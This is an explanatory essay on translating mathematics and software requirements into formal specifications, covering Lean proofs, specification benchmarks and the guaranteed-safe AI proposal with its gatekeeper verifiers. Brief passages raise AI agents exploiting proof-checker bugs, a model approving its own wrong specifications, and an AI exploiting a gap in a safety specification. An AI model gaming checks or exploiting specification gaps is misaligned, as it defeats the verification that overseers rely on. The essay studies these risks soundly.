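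A kernel cannot detect that a formal statement is too weak, and this problem is far more common than AI agents exploiting kernel bugs. Some mathematicians feared that agents would look for such bugs when they could not find a proof, but in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an agent try this unless told to.

### Whether the written proof is correct

Even if the formal statement is faithful and every kernel accepts its proof, the proof in the accompanying paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They wrote a proof that incorrectly factorizes the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting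 proof.

They found mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. One concerns a lemma about smooth functions F on a two-dimensional torus, and an operator N that differentiates in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using derivatives of F. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean version uses m + 5:

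- **Paper:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ C · ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁴
- **Lean:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ K · ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁵

The difference comes from how each proof sums a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Each extra derivative of F shrinks the terms by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and inverting N can enlarge them by the same factor, so four extra derivatives leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³. These have a finite sum in two dimensions, so the paper's bound holds. The Lean proof uses a series with exponent −4, which needs one more derivative.

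The Lean lemma is weaker than the paper's, but this is harmless. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and Lean has checked that the rest of the formal proof works with the lemmas it uses. The second example is a bound involving the pressure, where the Lean proof uses a different method from the paper's and gets a different bound.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. They are right that the code does not certify that proof. The distinction between checking the theorem and checking the written proof matters most to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas. An author who wants the paper checked needs faithful Lean versions of the main theorem and all the lemmas. Even then, an agent may prove a lemma by a different argument than the paper's.

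### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial p from a long list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. Deciding whether a single equation like this has a solution is already as hard as the halting problem, and checking that n exists requires deciding whether at least one of infinitely many such equations has no solution. With k ≥ 9 and a suitable list, no program can do this for every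 polynomial, even if it could solve the halting problem.

Lean does not expose the difficulty. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so the number the author defined does not exist. An obvious translation renders "smallest" as Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns 0 for the empty set. Lean then takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the proof.

The theorem rules out a translator that is right about every polynomial on the list. It does not show that any particular paper is hard to translate, and the example above takes only a few seconds' thought. A translator also doesn't have to decide whether n exists, because it can state that n exists as a separate claim in Lean and try to prove it. If it can't find a proof, it can ask the author, who should have justified the definition. The example is more useful as a warning about Lean's default values. Anyone reading a formal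 statement should check divisions, minimums and other operations for which Lean supplies a value where ordinary mathematics has none.

### Automatic checks and their limits

Reading every statement by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic tests. AIProver's scoring uses AI judges and back-translation into English. A back-translation can be wrong, and somebody still has to compare it with the original. It can also hide an error in a definition. For example, Codex's `linear f` would probably be translated back as "f is linear", which matches the original problem.

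AI judges can miss serious errors. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues recount that other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness, and that Lean experts quickly found serious errors. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but the Lean user Jack McCarthy could not find any that were formalized accurately.

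AI readers can still find real mistakes. In the Artificial Wasteland audit, agents compared the 26 Lean files with every sentence on the website about what the files prove. After some repairs, all the files passed six kernel checks, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the Lean code proved. The agents listed another 20 possible problems for later. Nobody measured how many problems the agents missed, so an AI judge's report of no errors would be weak evidence that a translation is faithful.

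If an expert has already written a correct formal statement, Lean can test whether a new one is equivalent to it. However, any two proved theorems are logically equivalent. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 implies Fermat's Last Theorem, because one can ignore the assumption and give the usual proof. A useful test must therefore restrict how the equivalence is proved. The metric BEq allows only a limited set of tactics, which should be able to rearrange a statement but not prove a hard theorem from scratch. But it also rejects some correct statements because they are worded too differently from the reference.

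*ShadowBench*, a benchmark by Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), replaces the single reference with several smaller theorems called shadows. If the intended theorem is that A implies both B and C, the shadows could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A generated theorem passes if it compiles, implies each shadow, and follows from all the shadows together. A theorem that omits C fails the check that it implies each shadow, and one with an extra conclusion fails the check that it follows from them. The test works because the proofs connecting the shadows to the generated theorem are written in advance, and most are a single short step. Equivalence alone would again mean little, because the shadows are proved theorems too.

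The benchmark has 178 problems from postgraduate to research level. A language model drafted the shadows, Lean confirmed that together they were equivalent to the intended theorem, and five mathematicians reviewed the material. The best system tested was Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Numina-Lean-Agent. Its output compiled for 61.8% of the problems but passed the shadow test for only 11.2%.

Han and colleagues also compared three automatic tests with the judgments of experts:

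| Test | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Shadow test | 98.8% |
| BEq+, a later version of BEq | 80.6% |
| Whether the code compiles | 17.8% |

If the experts accepted no outputs that failed to compile, the last figure implies that they rejected at least 82% of the outputs. A test that rejected everything would therefore have agreed with them slightly more often than BEq+ did, but clearly less often than the shadow test did.

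Both BEq and the shadow test require a correct formal statement to compare with, so they are useful for ranking systems but cannot directly check a new paper. The paper's author can still adapt the idea by listing a few consequences that the theorem should have and asking an agent to derive each one from the formal statement in a few lines. If a consequence needs a long proof, the statement may be too weak. The author can also remove one assumption at a time, as *The Twenty Lines* does for the Riemann hypothesis, and ask for a counterexample. It also helps to ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once, since contradictory assumptions would make the theorem true whatever its conclusion.

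## Writing specifications for software and for safe AI

A specification is a formal statement of what a program or system must or must not do. Translating requirements from ordinary language into a specification carries the same risk as translating a theorem, because a proof can be valid even if the formal statement is not what anyone wanted.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of integers and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements out of order. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, a method for generating harder tests, give seven sorting programs, all wrong. Five of them satisfy this specification. Apart from the one that returns the empty list, they return the first element alone, the first element repeated, a row of zeros, or the numbers 0, 1,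 2 and so on. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would exclude only two of the five. The specification has to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

```
def SortSpec (input output : List Int) : Prop :=
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ output.Perm input
```

The first condition means that no element is greater than a later one. The second means that both lists contain the same elements, each the same number of times. For any input, exactly one output satisfies both conditions.

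Experts can also overlook that a specification is too weak. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two arrays have in common, which expert reviewers had labeled "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and the result to have no repeats, so an empty list would always satisfy it. Automated tests revealed that the specification also needed to require every shared element to occur in the result.

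### A procedure

Most specifications have two parts. The precondition P describes the allowed inputs, and the postcondition Q describes how the output must relate to the input. A program C meets the specification if, for every input x,

P(x) → Q(x, C(x)).

A specification that is too weak can accept a wrong program, and one that is too strong rejects a correct program. Researchers use the terms soundness and completeness for the absence of these faults, but they disagree about which is which. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) and *VerusEval* (2026) call a specification sound if it accepts nothing wrong, whereas Lahiri calls it sound if it rejects nothing right. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking which definitions each paper uses.

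A reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. List the requirements and settle ambiguities. "Remove duplicates" could turn [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or into [1, 3, 4]. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers that Lahiri reports, this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.
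2. Draft the precondition and postcondition from the requirements, without copying what existing code does.
3. Test the draft on valid and invalid inputs, and on right and wrong outputs.
4. Check that some program can satisfy the specification and that not every program does.
5. Translate it back into ordinary language, definitions included, and have someone who knows the requirements read it.
6. Freeze the specification and prove the code against it.

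Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the third step with a program that finds the first position of a number k in a sorted array, counting from 0, or returns −1 if k is absent. Each kind of test catches a different faulty specification:

| Test | Example | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | The precondition forbids repeated numbers |
| Reject an invalid input | [3, 2, 3] | The precondition checks only the array's length |
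| Accept a right output | −1 for k = 24 in the first array | The postcondition leaves out the case where k is absent |
| Reject a wrong output | 3 for k = 20 in the first array | The postcondition allows any position of k |

Tests of outputs alone can miss a useless precondition. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of a specification that accepts every right output in the tests and rejects every wrong one, but accepts none of the required inputs. If no input meets the precondition, any program satisfies the specification, just as any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions in a theorem. No program can meet a contradictory postcondition on a valid input. Running one simple, trusted program on a few valid inputs and checking that the specification accepts both input and output would expose either fault.

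### How well models write specifications

Benchmarks differ mainly in how they decide whether a specification is right. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores code, specifications and proofs separately. It tests specifications on examples, originally about 20 per task. In 2025 the best general model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9% in one attempt.

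Bai and colleagues increased the number of tests more than 83-fold. They had language models write specifications and a stronger model write incorrect programs that satisfy them. They then added the wrong outputs that those specifications accepted as new tests. On the enlarged set, GPT-5.5's specification score fell from 68.8% to 44.4%, while its code score fell less, from 96.8% to 86.2%.

Agarwal and colleagues took 581 tasks from the programming contest site Codeforces, with specifications in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. Many of their tests come from "hacks", inputs that competitors designed to break each other's programs.

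*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion on 161 Lean tasks. A model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference, then write code and prove it correct. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents COINS, a framework in which a language model has to prove in the proof assistant Rocq that the specification accepts each correct output. The specification fails if the model can also prove that it accepts an incorrect one.

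| Benchmark | Model | Correct specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Verus-SpecGym | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| VERINA with added tests | GPT-5.5 | 44.4% |
| CLEVER, best of several attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% |
| COINS | Gemini 3 Pro | 28.0% |

The two lowest scores are weak evidence of how well the models write specifications. On COINS, Gemini 3 Pro also tried to prove that specifications written by human experts accept all correct outputs, and it succeeded for only 30.5% of them. A model that wrote specifications as well as the experts would therefore have scored about the same as Gemini did.

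Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI agents to audit the CLEVER benchmark and found errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all the findings. A common error was to write "P and Q" where the requirement was "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is empty, return 0" would become "the list is empty and the output is 0", which no program can satisfy when the list is not empty. Another 13 task descriptions allow a reasonable reading that differs from the reference. If every defensible reading counts as correct, Claude wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks. That figure may be somewhat high because agents judged what counted as correct, although the researchers inspected their work.

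Verus-SpecGym avoids both problems by running each specification on concrete examples. It also shows that a model can solve a problem without being able to specify it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 tasks for which it had written a wrong specification. When the model judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

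Proving that code meets a given specification is now the easier part, at least for short programs. GPT-5.4 wrote code and proved it correct for 72 of the 78 CLEVER tasks in which everything supplied was sound. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, the leader on AutoformBench, so the newest models would probably score higher on both tasks.

### When the code is already there

Programmers often want to verify existing code that may contain bugs, and a specification can copy those bugs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and the written requirements, without saying that the programs were wrong. A specification faithful to the requirements should make verification of these programs fail.

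Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications were invalid, wrong in some other way, or too complicated to classify. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the incorrect program passed verification. The specification reproduced the program's mistake in 111 of these cases and was too weak in the other 74. The models ran with their thinking mode off, so these results probably understate what they can do.

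Drafting from the requirements first, as in the second step of the procedure, raised the number of successes only from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of feedback from the verifier and an AI judge raised it to 799, or 29.5%.

Tests did much better in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that verified 98.2% of 110 programs in the language Dafny, and the programs' test suites exposed every defective specification. Exposing a few of the defects required tests that were supposed to fail.

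### Two compression programs

Adam Langley's experience shows how cheap the proving has become. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), he describes writing a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a widely used compression format. Part of the format is a table of states. Each state stands for a symbol and determines how many bits to read next and how to find the next state from them. Langley had language models prove that whenever his function produces a table, it has these properties:

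- The table has the right number of states.
- Each symbol has the right number of states for its probability.
- Every possible next state exists.
- For each symbol in use and each next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

The proof took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the quota on a $20-a-month subscription, though the models had to change some of his code to make it easier to reason about. For comparison, the team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation.

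The theorem does not completely specify the table. A function that never produces a table satisfies the theorem, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. A function that builds the right table and then shuffles its rows also satisfies it, although the shuffled table would decode existing files incorrectly. Langley also tested the function against three sample tables from the official description of Zstandard, which would catch both faults. The proof establishes only four properties, though for every input, and the tests complement it by checking the whole table for three inputs.

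Another project, lean-zip, has a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for data under one gigabyte. By itself, this theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports testing lean-zip on over 105 million automatically generated inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the Lean code, but they found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the archive reader, which nobody had verified and which crashed on a 156-byte file whose metadata gave the size of its contents as several exabytes. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

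Companies also translate written policies into logic. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks turn a document such as a returns policy into variables and logical rules, which the customer can review and test. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into the same logic, and a solver checks it against the rules. The solver's check is exact, but both translations can be wrong. For example, a policy that allows returns "within 30 days" may not state whether the period starts with the order or the delivery, so somebody has to decide which is meant.

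### Guaranteed-safe AI

A sorting program's specification mentions only its input and output. A specification for a robot or a power grid controller also has to deal with effects on the outside world, so a proof needs a formal description of that world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a general design for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its environment.
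- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a warehouse robot, the specification might require that the robot and a person are never in the same aisle. The world model would describe how fast people walk, how quickly the robot brakes and how often its sensors fail. Because sensors fail, the guarantee would usually be that, in model M, the robot violates specification S with probability at most ε. The AI that controls the robot can be arbitrarily complicated and opaque, as long as someone can find a proof of this bound.

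Autoformalization could help with both the specification and the world model. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) reviews 81 papers on translating ordinary language into formal languages, including work relevant to each. In some, researchers translate requirements into temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "never" and "eventually". In others, they translate descriptions of a situation into planning languages, which define the possible actions, when each is available and what it changes. A mistake in either translation can undermine the guarantee. For example, if the warehouse model sets people's top speed at two metres per second, the proof does not cover someone who runs faster than that.

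Szegedy, who proposed autoformalization as a route to general reasoning in 2020, is a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal. According to the summary of a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he contrasts the informal reasoning of language models, which is prone to errors and subversion, with formal reasoning that a machine can verify. He presents formal reasoning as a path to safe AI and as a source of training data for models that could surpass human scientists in specialized fields. Checked reasoning would prevent an AI from passing off a false deduction as a proof, but it would not prevent a correct deduction from a bad specification, and the same training data would make the models more capable.

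In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. In the original plan, AI would help experts build a world model and a specification for a domain such as an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" would then let an AI system act there only if it came with a proof that it met the specification.

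### Can anyone specify safety?

Critics doubt the approach can deliver guarantees about the dangers people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as a model of that world is accurate. Modeling a crowded street or a human body well enough to rule out all serious harm would require detailed rules and measurements that nobody has.

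Safety is also hard to specify. "Do no harm" has no agreed meaning for a formal text to capture, unlike sorting, which everyone understands the same way and which two short conditions define. People disagree about which risks are acceptable, whether an omission counts as harm, and how to weigh harm to one person against benefit to another. A better translator cannot settle these questions. Lahiri points out that, for ordinary software, only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. A safety specification for a powerful AI would have to satisfy many people who want different things.

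Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have three main replies. One is to begin with narrow domains where engineers already agree on limits, such as the safe range of voltages in a grid. Another is to use conservative models, which allow for more possibilities than will occur. If the model lets people move at up to ten metres per second in any direction, the proof still holds for anyone slower. The third is to have people review the specification and the world model, which should be far easier to understand than a neural network.

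The first reply is convincing, but it limits the guarantee to narrow uses. Conservative models protect against wrong numbers better than against missing mechanisms. The proofs about lean-zip covered every file under one gigabyte but assumed that Lean's runtime worked, and the runtime contained one of the bugs. A model that allows too many possibilities can also make the proof impossible, since no robot can avoid a person who might appear anywhere at any moment.

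Human reviewers can miss errors even in short specifications and carefully curated benchmarks. Experts missed that an empty list satisfied a two-line specification, and half of CLEVER's references contained errors. Reviewers do better with tests, counterexamples and deliberate attempts to satisfy the specification in an unwanted way. A serious review of a safety specification would need all three.

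Even a statement that experts have studied for decades can fail to express what they intended. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement in 2000. The question is roughly whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that the speed becomes infinite somewhere. Option A is the claim that this never happens when no external force acts on the fluid. Option C is the claim that smooth solutions can break down, but it allows an external force, so both could be true.

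OpenAI's proof of September 2026 used option C, with a force constructed for the proof. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that most experts had been thinking of fluids without such a force. Within two weeks, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre concluded that "the Clay Problem is settled", but that the main problem about the equations remains open.

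This failure differs from a mistranslation, because a faithful formal version of option C would have allowed the same solution. The written statement was broader than what most specialists cared about, and few of them had considered that the equations might blow up only with an external force. In mathematics such a gap does little harm, since the unforced problem remains open. An AI system that found a similar gap in a safety specification could do harm even though its proof was valid.
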